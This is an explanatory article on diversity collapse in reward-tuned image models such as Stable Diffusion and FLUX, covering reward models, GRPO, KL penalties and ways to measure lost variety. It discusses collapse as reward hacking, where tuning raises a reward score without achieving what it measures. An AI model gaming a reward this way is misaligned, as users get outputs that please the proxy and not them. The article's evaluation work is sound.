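# Testing reward-tuned image models for lost diversity with rare prompts, repeated sampling and human judges

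## What is diversity collapse in an image model tuned on rewards?

Diversity collapse is a large loss of variety in the images a text-to-image model produces. It tends to follow training that makes individual images more pleasing. A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written prompt and random noise into an image; Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two widely used families. After the main training, developers often train the model, now called the base model, further to raise its score from a reward model, a separate program that predicts which images people prefer. The result is a reward-tuned model. As the score rises, the images may become more alike. For example, requests for ten different portraits may produce ten versions of one face, or a request for a black-and-white photograph may produce an image in the same glossy colour as all the others. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in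 *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this "preference mode collapse" and class it as reward hacking, in which training raises a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

### From noise to picture

Most of these models generate images by removing noise. During the main training, developers add random noise to captioned real images and train a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes a little of it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used fifty such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network receives the prompt at every step, which steers the image toward matching it. The layout forms early and the fine detail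 late. A sampling setting called guidance pushes each step harder toward the prompt, which usually reduces variety.

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number used to start it. The same model, prompt, settings and seed produce the same image, but changing only the seed produces a different one. The prompt "an apple" doesn't specify the colour of the apple, the table under it or the direction of the light, so those details depend on the noise.

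*All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that certain seeds give markedly more accurate compositions than others. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes seeds by the style and layout they tend to produce, and tests whether deliberately choosing a mix of seeds gives more varied pictures. Mixing seeds this way made layouts more varied with Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not with SDXL Turbo, a faster model. A fair comparison of two models therefore uses the same seeds for both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* when they show collapsed and uncollapsed outputs side by side.

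### How people's choices become a score

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built PickScore, one of the standard reward models, from choices people made in a web app, as they describe in *Pick-a-Pic*. Anyone could type a prompt and get two images. The user picked the better one or declared a tie, the app replaced the loser with a new image, and the user chose again. The training data contained 583,747 of these choices from 4,375 people.

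PickScore turns the prompt into one list of numbers and the image into another, and the score measures how well the two lists line up. Training adjusts the network until the scores reproduce the choices. If the two images score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that the user picks the first is

exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)).

Two images with equal scores have the same predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to about 73%. On prompts kept out of training, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time. Human annotators, who saw the prompt but did not know what its writer had in mind, matched it 68.0% of the time, and random guessing 56.8%. HPSv2.1, the other reward model common in this literature, has the same basic design. Researchers still fit rewards to the Pick-a-Pic choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a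 separate reward for each of 631 users.

The score depends on one prompt and one image. Training compares two images, but only to rank one against the other, and the formula doesn't account for what else the model has generated. Ten copies of a good image therefore receive ten times the score of one, with no penalty for repetition.

### Two ways of tuning on the score

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing methods into direct backpropagation and reinforcement learning.

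Direct backpropagation relies on the reward model being a neural network, which makes it possible to calculate the reward's gradient, the direction in which the image would have to change to score higher. The method carries that gradient back through the denoising steps to adjust the image model's weights. Clark and colleagues raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster this way than an earlier reinforcement learning method had, and they used compute most efficiently when they sent the gradient through only the last denoising step. For this test they trained on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring ones.

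Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient from the reward, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number, including one that counts the giraffes in a picture. Policy-gradient methods, which make the model's better-scoring outputs more likely, now dominate. The most popular is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came from work on language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the kind of image model now in common use, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

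GRPO draws a group of images from one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four images score 22.0, 22.4, 22.6 and 23.0 (invented figures). The mean is 22.5 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so the scores become roughly −1.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +1.4. Training then makes the denoising steps behind the last two images more likely and the steps behind the first two less likely. This only works if the images in the group vary. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model in the Flow-GRPO experiments, normally uses no randomness beyond the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step during training. But the calculation doesn't include how much the images differ from one another, so four near-copies with these scores would get the same four numbers as four quite different pictures.

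Both families can add a penalty for drifting from the base model, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without such a penalty, a model would maximize its reward by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt.

### What a model can lose

People use "collapse" for at least three losses, and a model can suffer any of them alone.

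One form of diversity collapse is a loss of variety within a prompt, where images differ less when only the seed changes. Flow-GRPO reports that after training on PickScore without the KL penalty, different seeds gave nearly identical images.

Diversity can also collapse across prompts, so that images look too similar even when the prompts ask for different subjects, styles or layouts. They often share a house style, a recurring look that appears whatever the prompt says. Users noticed this long before there were benchmarks for it. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions "the Midjourney look", and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* page advertises a model that overcomes a common "AI look" problem. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two GRPO-tuned versions of FLUX drew near-identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept to one bright look even when the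 prompt asked for "low key" or "black and white".

The remaining loss is of rare concepts, meaning entities, artworks, scenes or combinations that seldom occur in the training data. The tuned model no longer draws them, or draws something more common instead. Chen and colleagues show tuned models failing on "Big Chungus", a fat cartoon rabbit from an internet joke, and on Iron Man. These examples show that tuned models can fail to draw named subjects, but they are weak evidence about the effect of rarity, because they were hand-picked, come with no count of failures, and include a well-known character in Iron Man.

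An invented example shows how these losses can occur separately. Suppose a base model has three tuned versions, and each version gets the same requests: twenty images of an apple, each from a different random seed, a woodcut of a harbour, a watercolour of the same harbour, and an okapi, a striped-legged relative of the giraffe.

- Version A draws the same red apple on the same wooden table twenty times. Its woodcut looks like a woodcut, its watercolour like a watercolour, and its okapi is right.
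- Version B draws green apples, cut apples and apples on a branch, and a recognisable okapi, all in soft golden light with a blurred background. The woodcut and the watercolour come out as two glossy paintings.
- Version C varies its apples and keeps the two harbour styles apart, but its okapi is a zebra.

A has lost variety within a prompt, B has lost range across prompts, and C has lost a rare concept.

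Real models can also show little variety by default in things they can draw when asked. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked an older model, LDM2.1, for refrigerators and got little variety of colour. When they named a colour in the prompt, the model drew it. They also found that as widely used models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, they got better at drawing what a prompt specifies but less varied when the prompt leaves things open. This comparison across model sizes does not isolate reward tuning, but it means that a good result on one kind of variety is no evidence about another.

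Kang and colleagues also distinguish diversity collapse from what they call semantic collapse, where images from an over-tuned model stop showing recognisable content. A model with diversity collapse may still produce excellent images, which is why it passes the usual test.

### Why choosing the better of two images misses all this

In the usual human test, a rater sees a prompt with one image from each model and says which is better. Chen and colleagues compared five models at once this way, using 100 prompts and one seed per prompt. Their 20 evaluators judged detail, colour, fit to the prompt and overall appeal. This is a sensible way to measure quality, but with only one image per model for each prompt, raters can't tell how much a model's images vary between seeds.

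Repetition can even help a tuned model win comparisons against its base model. Suppose the base model draws a hundred apples, a rater ranks them from best to worst, and the tuned model returns the tenth best every time. That apple beats 90 of the hundred, loses to nine and ties with itself, so the tuned model wins about 90% of comparisons with a picture the base model could already draw.

A house style goes undetected for a different reason. The golden light in version B's pictures is attractive in each of them and becomes a fault only when somebody looks at many together. *Generative AI mode collapse* explains that the problem persists because the default output looks polished and the loss shows only across a whole body of work. Rare concepts are the partial exception, since a rater should vote against version C if it draws a zebra instead of an okapi. But this will happen only if the prompt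 list includes okapis and the rater knows what one looks like, and ordinary prompt lists contain few such subjects.

Automatic scores that rate images one by one have the same weakness. The Flow-GRPO experiments include a clear example. The team trained on PickScore once with the KL penalty and once without, then scored both results and the base model on a separate set of prompts. Higher is better in every column.

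| Model | Aesthetic | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Tuned, no KL penalty (collapsed) | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| Tuned, with KL penalty | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The collapsed model beats the base model on all five measures. Against the version that kept its variety, it wins on two and loses on three by small margins, so a reader could not tell from these scores which of the two draws the same picture from every seed. However, the team suggests that the scores held up partly because they overlap with PickScore, the training target. The team also supports its claim of collapse only with example images and did not measure diversity, as Chen and colleagues point out.

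Raters need to see several images from each model at once to judge its variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) show raters two sets of eight images side by side, arguing that generic rating forms do not probe for diversity.

### The two prompt tests

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the seed. It detects a loss of variety within a prompt, so it would quickly reveal the problem in version A. It would miss the problem in version C, and it gives only weak evidence about B, since images from one prompt can't show whether the model uses golden light for everything or only for apples. The rare-prompt test asks for unusual subjects, artworks, styles and scenes and checks whether each one appears. It detects C's missing zebra, and it detects B's house style when a prompt asks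 for a look that conflicts with it, but it could miss the problem in A. It is still worth running each rare prompt with a few seeds, because a single failed image could result from an unlucky seed rather than a lost concept. Both tests also have to be run on the base model with the same prompts and seeds, because a subject the tuned model can't draw, such as an okapi, may have been beyond the base model too.

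## Why does training on a reward narrow what a model draws?

Reward tuning narrows a model's output for two main reasons. First, maximizing an average score favours a prompt's top-scoring image over every other, whatever the score measures, so images from the same prompt become alike. Second, common reward models score glossy, smooth images higher than people would, which helps to explain why different prompts drift toward one look.

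### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model draws image x, p(x) the same probability for the model in training, and r(x) the reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the p that maximizes

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p_base(x)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and β sets how much it counts.

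Adding a little probability to image x changes this total at the rate r(x) − β(log(p(x)/p_base(x)) + 1). At the maximum the rate must be the same for every image, because otherwise moving probability from an image with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would still bring a gain. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(x) gives

p_opt(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base model's distribution, exponentially tilted by the reward. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for image models.

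Z cancels when we compare two images a and b:

p_opt(a) / p_opt(b) = (p_base(a) / p_base(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

Suppose b has the highest reward. Then r(a) − r(b) is negative, and as β falls toward zero, the exponential shrinks toward zero too, however common a was in the base model. All the probability ends up on b. Liu and colleagues assume here that only one image has the highest reward. If several tie, they share the probability in the base model's proportions.

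### Three looks for one harbour

Suppose a base model answers the prompt "a harbour" with a photograph 60% of the time, a watercolour 30% and a glossy digital painting 10%. Every photograph gets a reward of 0, every watercolour 1 and every glossy painting 2. The last column of the table gives the effective number of looks, which is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p log p. It is 3 when all three looks are equally likely and 1 when only one appears.

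| | Photograph | Watercolour | Glossy painting | Average reward | Effective number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 2.98 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the average reward doubles and variety increases, because looks that the base model seldom drew earn higher rewards. Whether mild tuning reduces variety depends on which looks are rewarded. If the rewards are reversed, so that photographs get 2 and glossy paintings get 0, β = 1 cuts the effective number to about 1.68. Strong tuning narrows the output in either case.

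The exponential in this formula is never zero, so a model trained with a KL penalty keeps some probability on every option the base model had. But that probability can be very small. At β = 0.25 the photograph, once the usual answer, turns up about once in 525 images. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from the same formula that a model with a KL penalty cannot collapse, which is true only if collapse means that an option's probability falls to exactly zero.

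In practice β is small. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for text-to-image training, and *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001. These values don't belong in the table above, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to the gaps between rewards, and GRPO rescales those gaps when it divides by the standard deviation. Images scoring 22.45, 22.49, 22.51 and 22.55 produce the same training signal as the earlier example's 22.0, 22.4, 22.6 and 23.0. As the images converge and their scores bunch together, the division magnifies the remaining differences, which has the same effect as lowering β on the original scores.

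The same coefficient can also have different effects on different models. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) used a related penalty with PickScore as the reward. SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

### Is collapse inevitable?

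Jena and colleagues argue that without a penalty, training on a reward inevitably narrows what a model draws. Their proof uses the calculus of variations, but the result also follows from how averages work. A model's average reward is the average of its images' rewards, weighted by how likely the model is to draw each one. It can't exceed the highest of those rewards, and any probability on a lower-scoring image pulls it down. The distribution with the highest average reward therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring image. This holds for any reward function and any training method that maximizes average reward.

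Clark and colleagues attributed reward hacking to deficiencies in existing rewards and tried to prevent it by randomly switching off more than 95% of the reward model during training, but the images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues dispute this explanation, pointing out that the reward averaged over the random switching is just another fixed reward function with its own peak.

The proof needs several assumptions:

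- Training has no penalty for leaving the base model.
- The model can take on any probability distribution at all. A real network can't, although Jena and colleagues still saw severe loss of variety when they trained only a small set of added weights.
- The reward isn't flat at its maximum. If a few separate images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal.

The last assumption is reasonable for PickScore, which rarely gives two images the same score, but it fails for a program that counts giraffes, since every picture with the right number gets full marks. Such a reward still doesn't protect variety. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* that when several outputs share the maximum, a model that always produces one of them gets the same reward as a model that produces them all.

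"Inevitable" also describes the endpoint of perfect optimization, and developers stop training long before that. The proof doesn't give a rate, so developers can't use it to predict how much variety a model will have lost after a thousand updates.

### How training approaches the optimum

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, supply a simple model of the route. They divide a model's output into looks, where look k has share w_k and average reward r_k. If R is the average reward over all looks, then

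dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − R).

A look's share grows while it scores above the current average, R, and shrinks while it scores below. In the harbour example R starts at 0.5, so photographs lose share while watercolours and glossy paintings gain it. R rises during training, and once it passes 1, watercolours also score below average and begin to disappear.

The exact solution to this equation is w_k(t) ∝ w_k(0) · exp(r_k t), which is the formula for p_opt with t in place of 1/β. Without any penalty, training reaches the β = 1 row of the table after one unit of time and the β = 0.25 row after four. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty, and the same run can widen a model's output at first and narrow it later. The equation is an idealization because it treats each look's average reward as fixed and lets the shares change independently, which the shared weights of a real network don't allow.

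With a penalty, training should in theory settle at p_opt. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu et al.) explains why it may overshoot. GRPO estimates both the reward and the penalty from images that the current model has just drawn. While photographs still appear in these samples, the penalty pushes their probability back up. Once they stop appearing, the samples no longer provide this correction, even though it is most needed then.

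Sampling also puts looks that were rare from the start at a disadvantage. The formula raises the probability of any high-reward look, however uncommon, but training can reward only images the model generates. A look with a base probability of 1% has about a 21% chance of appearing in a group of 24 images. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies even to their own method, which they designed to preserve variety.

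### Why the usual entropy measure misses the collapse

Researchers who train language models often watch for collapse by tracking entropy, and add a bonus for keeping it high. A language model picks each word from a list of probabilities, and entropy falls when those probabilities concentrate on one word. Tan and colleagues show that the same check fails for flow models, which include image models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

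During GRPO training, a flow model makes each denoising step in two parts. The network computes a mean, which is its best guess at the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then adds Gaussian noise around that mean, in an amount σ_t²dt that a preset noise schedule fixes for each step. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread:

H_t = d/2 + (d/2) log(2π σ_t² dt),

where d is the number of dimensions. The network's weights appear nowhere in this expression. Training changes the mean and leaves the spread alone, so the entropy of every step stays constant whatever happens to the pictures.

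A model can lose variety even when the entropy of each step stays the same. Suppose an image is a single number, and a model makes it in one step from a starting point that is either "left" or "right" with equal chance. The base model moves left starts to −5 and right starts to +5, then adds noise with standard deviation 1. The tuned model moves both to +5 and adds the same noise. The entropy of the step is about 1.42 in both models, but the variance of the finished numbers drops from 26 to 1. Adding up the entropies of all the steps in a longer process doesn't reveal the loss either, because the sum depends only on the starting noise and the noise added at each step, which training doesn't change.

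Tan and colleagues checked this on real training runs. Entropy stayed almost flat, as did the variance in the compressed representation where the model does its denoising, but the variance of the images fell, both in their pixels and in the features that the reward model uses. Adding a standard entropy bonus did not increase variety between seeds. One measure of that variety was 0.53 with the bonus and 0.54 without it, compared with 0.70 for the base model. The bonus did lower some quality scores, which rewarding a constant quantity could not do. This is probably because training has to estimate the entropy from samples, which adds noise.

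The fixed noise schedule also weakens the KL penalty in the early denoising steps, where it could preserve the most variety. At each step the penalty equals the squared distance between the tuned and base models' means, divided by 2σ_t²dt. The noise is strongest in the early steps, so a shift of a given size is penalized least there. *DiverseGRPO* reports that the first third of the steps accounts for about 66% of the variety among finished images, as measured by starting several images from a shared intermediate state.

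### The reverse-KL account

If step entropy stays constant, something else must cause the collapse. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the direction in which training compares two distributions, which matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. With q as the target and p as the model, reverse KL is Σ p log(p/q) and forward KL is Σ q log(q/p). *TMPO* (2026) explains that a look the model has dropped adds nothing to the reverse sum, because p is zero there. In the forward sum, it adds an infinite amount. Minimizing forward KL therefore forces the model to cover everything in the target, while minimizing reverse KL lets it settle on one peak, a behaviour known as mode seeking.

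If the target is the β = 1 row of the table, a model that draws only watercolours has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of about 0.97. A model that matched the target exactly would have a reverse KL of zero, so reverse KL does penalise this collapse, and *TMPO* goes too far in saying it doesn't. But the penalty is finite, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Tan and colleagues then prove that each policy-gradient update initially moves in the direction that reduces the reverse KL to a target distribution. The target is the previous model's distribution multiplied by exp(A), where A is an image's normalized score within its group. This is the tilted formula again, with the previous round's model as the base. The target excludes looks that the previous model no longer drew, so each round starts from a narrower range of looks than the last. In their runs, the target, the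 rewards and the images all became less spread out over training.

The second term in their full expression is the divergence from the previous model. It has a plus sign in a quantity that training maximizes, so it favours moving away from the previous model, although they describe it as holding the update back. The term doesn't affect the initial direction of an update, and the main result still holds, but the restraint in GRPO has to come from its limit on the size of each update and from any separate KL penalty.

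The direction of the divergence may matter less than this account suggests. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) challenges the usual rule. It argues that the reward, the base model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the target, and that with a weak penalty the target is usually concentrated under both forward and reverse KL. The harbour table supports this, because the optimum at β = 0.25 is 95% glossy paintings. A model that matched it perfectly would have zero divergence in both directions and would still have collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Mode seeking can explain why training loses a look that the target still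 contains, but collapse can also happen without it.

### What perceptual entropy measures

Tan and colleagues propose to measure randomness in terms of what is visible. Their perceptual entropy starts from the same denoising step, with its mean and its noisy sample. It converts both into pixels and passes each through an encoder, a network that turns an image into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, so that similar images get similar lists. The measure is then, up to a constant, the average of

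‖embedding of the sample − embedding of the mean‖² / (2σ_t²dt).

The denominator is still fixed, but the numerator can now change with training. Perceptual entropy is high when the noise in a step leads to pictures that the encoder represents differently, and low when the noise only alters details that don't affect the encoder's output. Tan and colleagues give the example of a portrait whose eyes change slightly in size, which shifts the compressed representation but barely changes the picture's meaning. In their training runs, reward rose as perceptual entropy fell.

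This quantity isn't strictly an entropy, because it leaves out a correction for how the encoder stretches and squeezes the space of images. It measures how far one noisy step scatters around its own mean, and doesn't compare the finished images from two seeds. In the toy case, where both starting points end up near +5, this scatter could stay the same while the variety disappears. The link between the scatter and variety across seeds therefore needs testing, as Tan and colleagues do when they use perceptual entropy as a training bonus. The result also depends on the encoder. For some runs they use PickScore's own, so a difference that PickScore doesn't register can't count toward the total.

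### The reward model's own bias

If the reward model scores one kind of image highest, training on that reward narrows the images from one prompt, whatever that kind is. The kind it favors determines what the remaining images look like, and Chen and colleagues believe that bias in the reward model is a primary cause of collapse.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, the tuned model produced an oily, over-rendered picture from a prompt for a minimalist image. A person would give it a low score for missing the requested style, but the reward model scored it highly. They report that HPSv2.1 especially leads models toward overly smooth, glossy images, and that other teams had noticed the same. They also found that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. That suggests the reward model can detect the gloss but doesn't penalize it unless the prompt conflicts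 with it. These examples don't measure how often the problem occurs, and scoring real artworks would provide stronger evidence.

Jena and colleagues saw something similar with both PickScore and HPSv2. Their tuned models drew more cartoon-like, dreamy pictures, even for prompts that contained the word "photo". They also scored consistently below their base models on CLIP, a separate measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

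The formula for p_opt shows how such a bias becomes a house style. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, one for how well the image fits the prompt and one for gloss, whatever the prompt. Then

p_opt(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(fit/β) · exp(gloss/β).

The last factor is the same for every prompt. Suppose the base model draws a glossy picture for a woodcut prompt 10% of the time, all its pictures fit the prompt equally well, and gloss adds one point to the reward. The glossy share rises to 23% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 0.25. The same happens with the watercolour and photograph prompts, so pictures for all three end up with the same finish. A reward model could prevent this by deducting more for the wrong style than it adds for gloss, but the reward model failed to do this for the minimalist prompt.

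Chen and colleagues blame biased rewards, while Jena and colleagues deny that deficient rewards are the cause. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the inevitability proof applies to one prompt at a time. A perfect reward model would still push a tuned model toward a single image per prompt, but that image would be in the style the prompt asked for, such as a woodcut or a photograph. Removing the bias would therefore help version B from the earlier example, whose pictures all share a golden light, but it would not bring back version A's green apples.

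## What does generating many images from one prompt reveal?

Generating many images from one prompt shows how much a model's images vary when only the noise changes, and how much of that variation reward tuning removes. In one comparison, tuning two versions of Stable Diffusion cut the average distance between images from the same prompt by 40 to 49%. Repeated sampling also shows that base models strongly favor certain features before any reward tuning. For example, they draw almost every cookie round.

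### Running the test

The tester uses the same prompt and list of seeds for both models, generating one image per seed from the base model and one from the tuned model. Guidance, image size and the number of denoising steps also stay the same. Because the seeds are shared, the tester can compare each tuned image side by side with the base image that started from the same noise. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues used 40 prompts with 40 seeds each, which made 1,600 images per model.

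The number of seeds limits what the test can detect. If a model draws some look with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n images is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For each set size, the last column of the table gives the value of p at which the set would miss the look only 5% of the time.

| Images per prompt | Chance of seeing a 10% look | Chance of seeing a 1% look | Look missed only 5% of the time |
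|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 53% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | 7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 3% |

Four images per prompt are often enough to detect a model that produces similar images for every prompt, but they can't show that the model has stopped producing a particular look. A model that draws green apples half the time and red ones otherwise will still draw only red apples in about 6% of four-image sets.

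A few seeds per prompt are enough to estimate average variety over many prompts. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) generated five images for each of 400 prompts and reported their measure of variety with a margin of ±0.003. But extra seeds can't replace extra prompts. Forty images from one prompt form 780 pairs, but those pairs reuse the same 40 images and describe a single prompt.

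### Prompts that leave something open

The prompt "a cookie" leaves a model free to vary details such as the shape, topping, plate and light. "A round chocolate-chip cookie on a white plate, seen from above" fixes most of these. If the longer prompt produces near-identical pictures, the model may just be following instructions well. The base model's pictures would probably look alike too, leaving little variety for tuning to remove.

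In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) built a tool that varies images in whatever respect a user asks for. They kept a training prompt only if a language model could name at least three meaningful ways to vary it.

Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, also varied the setting around each subject, with prompts such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities" and "a cookie in a volcano crater". To check how common the settings were, they counted how often the nouns in each prompt occurred together in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images that developers have used for training. The average was 30,655 times for ordinary prompts and 956 for unusual ones. A setting can reasonably limit the variety of images, since many Christmas cookies are shaped like trees. But if the cookie in the crater is also round, the shape is probably tied to the word "cookie"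 rather than to one familiar scene.

### The distance between pairs of images

The simplest measure of an image set is its mean pairwise distance. For n images from one prompt, it is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum runs over every pair once and d is the distance between two images. Testers then average D over their prompts. The main choice is what to use for d:

- **LPIPS** compares a network's responses to two images at matching positions. It reacts to texture and layout, so moving the same apple from left to right increases the distance.
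- **CLIP** embeddings come from a network trained to match images with captions, which makes them sensitive to subject and style.
- **DINO** embeddings come from a network trained on images without captions.
- **DreamSim** combines embeddings from CLIP and DINO networks, with further training on people's judgements of which images look alike.

The distance between two embeddings is usually calculated from their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some teams use 1 minus the similarity as the distance. Others use the squared straight-line distance, which is exactly twice as large if the embeddings have length one. Two results both labelled DreamSim can therefore be on different scales.

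Embeddings can miss differences that a person would notice at once. In an example from Rassin and colleagues, standard measures treat two pictures that differ only in the colour of a bottle as very similar.

Distance measures can also count mistakes as variety. Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to rewrite one prompt into four, and in one experiment they rewarded it only for how much the resulting images differed. The diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but a score for how well the images matched the original prompt fell from 0.865 to 0.228, so much of the added variety came from pictures of the wrong thing. Similarly, a base model that sometimes draws the wrong animal will score higher on diversity, and tuning that corrects the error will lower the score. Testers should report a prompt-match score next to any measure of distance.

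### The Vendi score

The Vendi score expresses variety as an effective number of distinct images. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, define it in these steps:

1. Fill a square table K with the similarity of every pair of images. Each image has similarity 1 to itself.
2. Divide the table by the number of images, n, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative, and they add up to 1.
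3. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If the images fall into groups of exact copies, and images from different groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. Three copies of one apple picture and one completely different picture give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a Vendi score of about 1.75. This is the same calculation as the effective number of looks in the harbour example.

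Real images are usually alike to some degree. Suppose that every pair among four images has the same similarity, s. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 3s)/4, and the remaining three are (1 − s)/4 each. At s = 0.9 these come to 0.925 and three times 0.025, so the score is

exp(−0.925 log 0.925 − 3 × 0.025 log 0.025) = exp(0.349) ≈ 1.42.

| Similarity of every pair | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Rescaled to 0–1 |
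|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.925, then 0.025 three times | 1.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.625, then 0.125 three times | 2.93 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.25 four times | 4.00 | 1 |

The last column subtracts 1 from the Vendi score and divides the result by n − 1, as Khanuja and colleagues do. The Vendi score falls faster as similarity rises. It drops by about one effective image as similarity goes from 0 to 0.5, and by about one and a half from 0.5 to 0.9.

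Friedman and Dieng prefer the Vendi score to the mean pairwise distance partly because the mean levels off as variety grows. If 40 images divide evenly among two, four or eight completely different looks, the mean distance is 0.51, 0.77 or 0.90, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8.

The mean distance also doesn't capture how attributes combine. Suppose two apple pictures have similarity 1 if they match in both colour and cut, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. One set contains two pictures of whole red apples and two of sliced green ones. Another contains one picture of each of the four combinations of colour and cut. Both sets have a mean distance of 0.67, but the first has a Vendi score of 2 and the second 2.83.

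The Vendi score's main drawback is that it depends on the number of images. Four images with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 score 1.42, while forty score about 1.97, although the pictures are equally alike in both sets. The rescaled version falls instead, from 0.14 with four images to 0.02 with forty, so only scores from sets of equal size are comparable. The result also depends on the embedding used to measure similarity. A colour difference that barely changes the CLIP embedding will barely change the Vendi score.

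### Counting attributes

Rassin and colleagues designed GRADE to identify what has stopped varying, which a distance or a Vendi score doesn't do. GRADE counts the values of named attributes, such as the shape of a cookie or whether an umbrella is open.

GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, writes three ordinary prompts and three unusual ones for each subject. None of the prompts mentions the attributes under test. The image model generates 100 pictures from each prompt. GPT-4o also writes questions, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", with a list of possible answers, and then answers them for every picture. In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of three human annotators 90.2% of the time. GRADE discards images with no valid answer, most of which don't show the subject at all, so that a picture without a cookie isn't counted as showing an unusual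 cookie.

If pₖ is the share of images with answer k, and the list has m possible answers, the score for that attribute is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ / log m.

This score is 0 when every image has the same value and 1 when all the listed values are equally common. The score also depends on how many values are listed. If 98% of cookies are round and the rest are square, the score is 0.14 when the list contains only those two shapes and 0.05 when it contains six.

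Rassin and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 subjects, generating 60,000 images per model. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The highest score was 0.64, for two early versions of Stable Diffusion and one version of DeepFloyd, and the lowest was 0.47, for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. These scores pool all six prompts for each subject. Scores for single prompts were lower, from 0.32 to 0.54, because the setting in the prompt stays the same.

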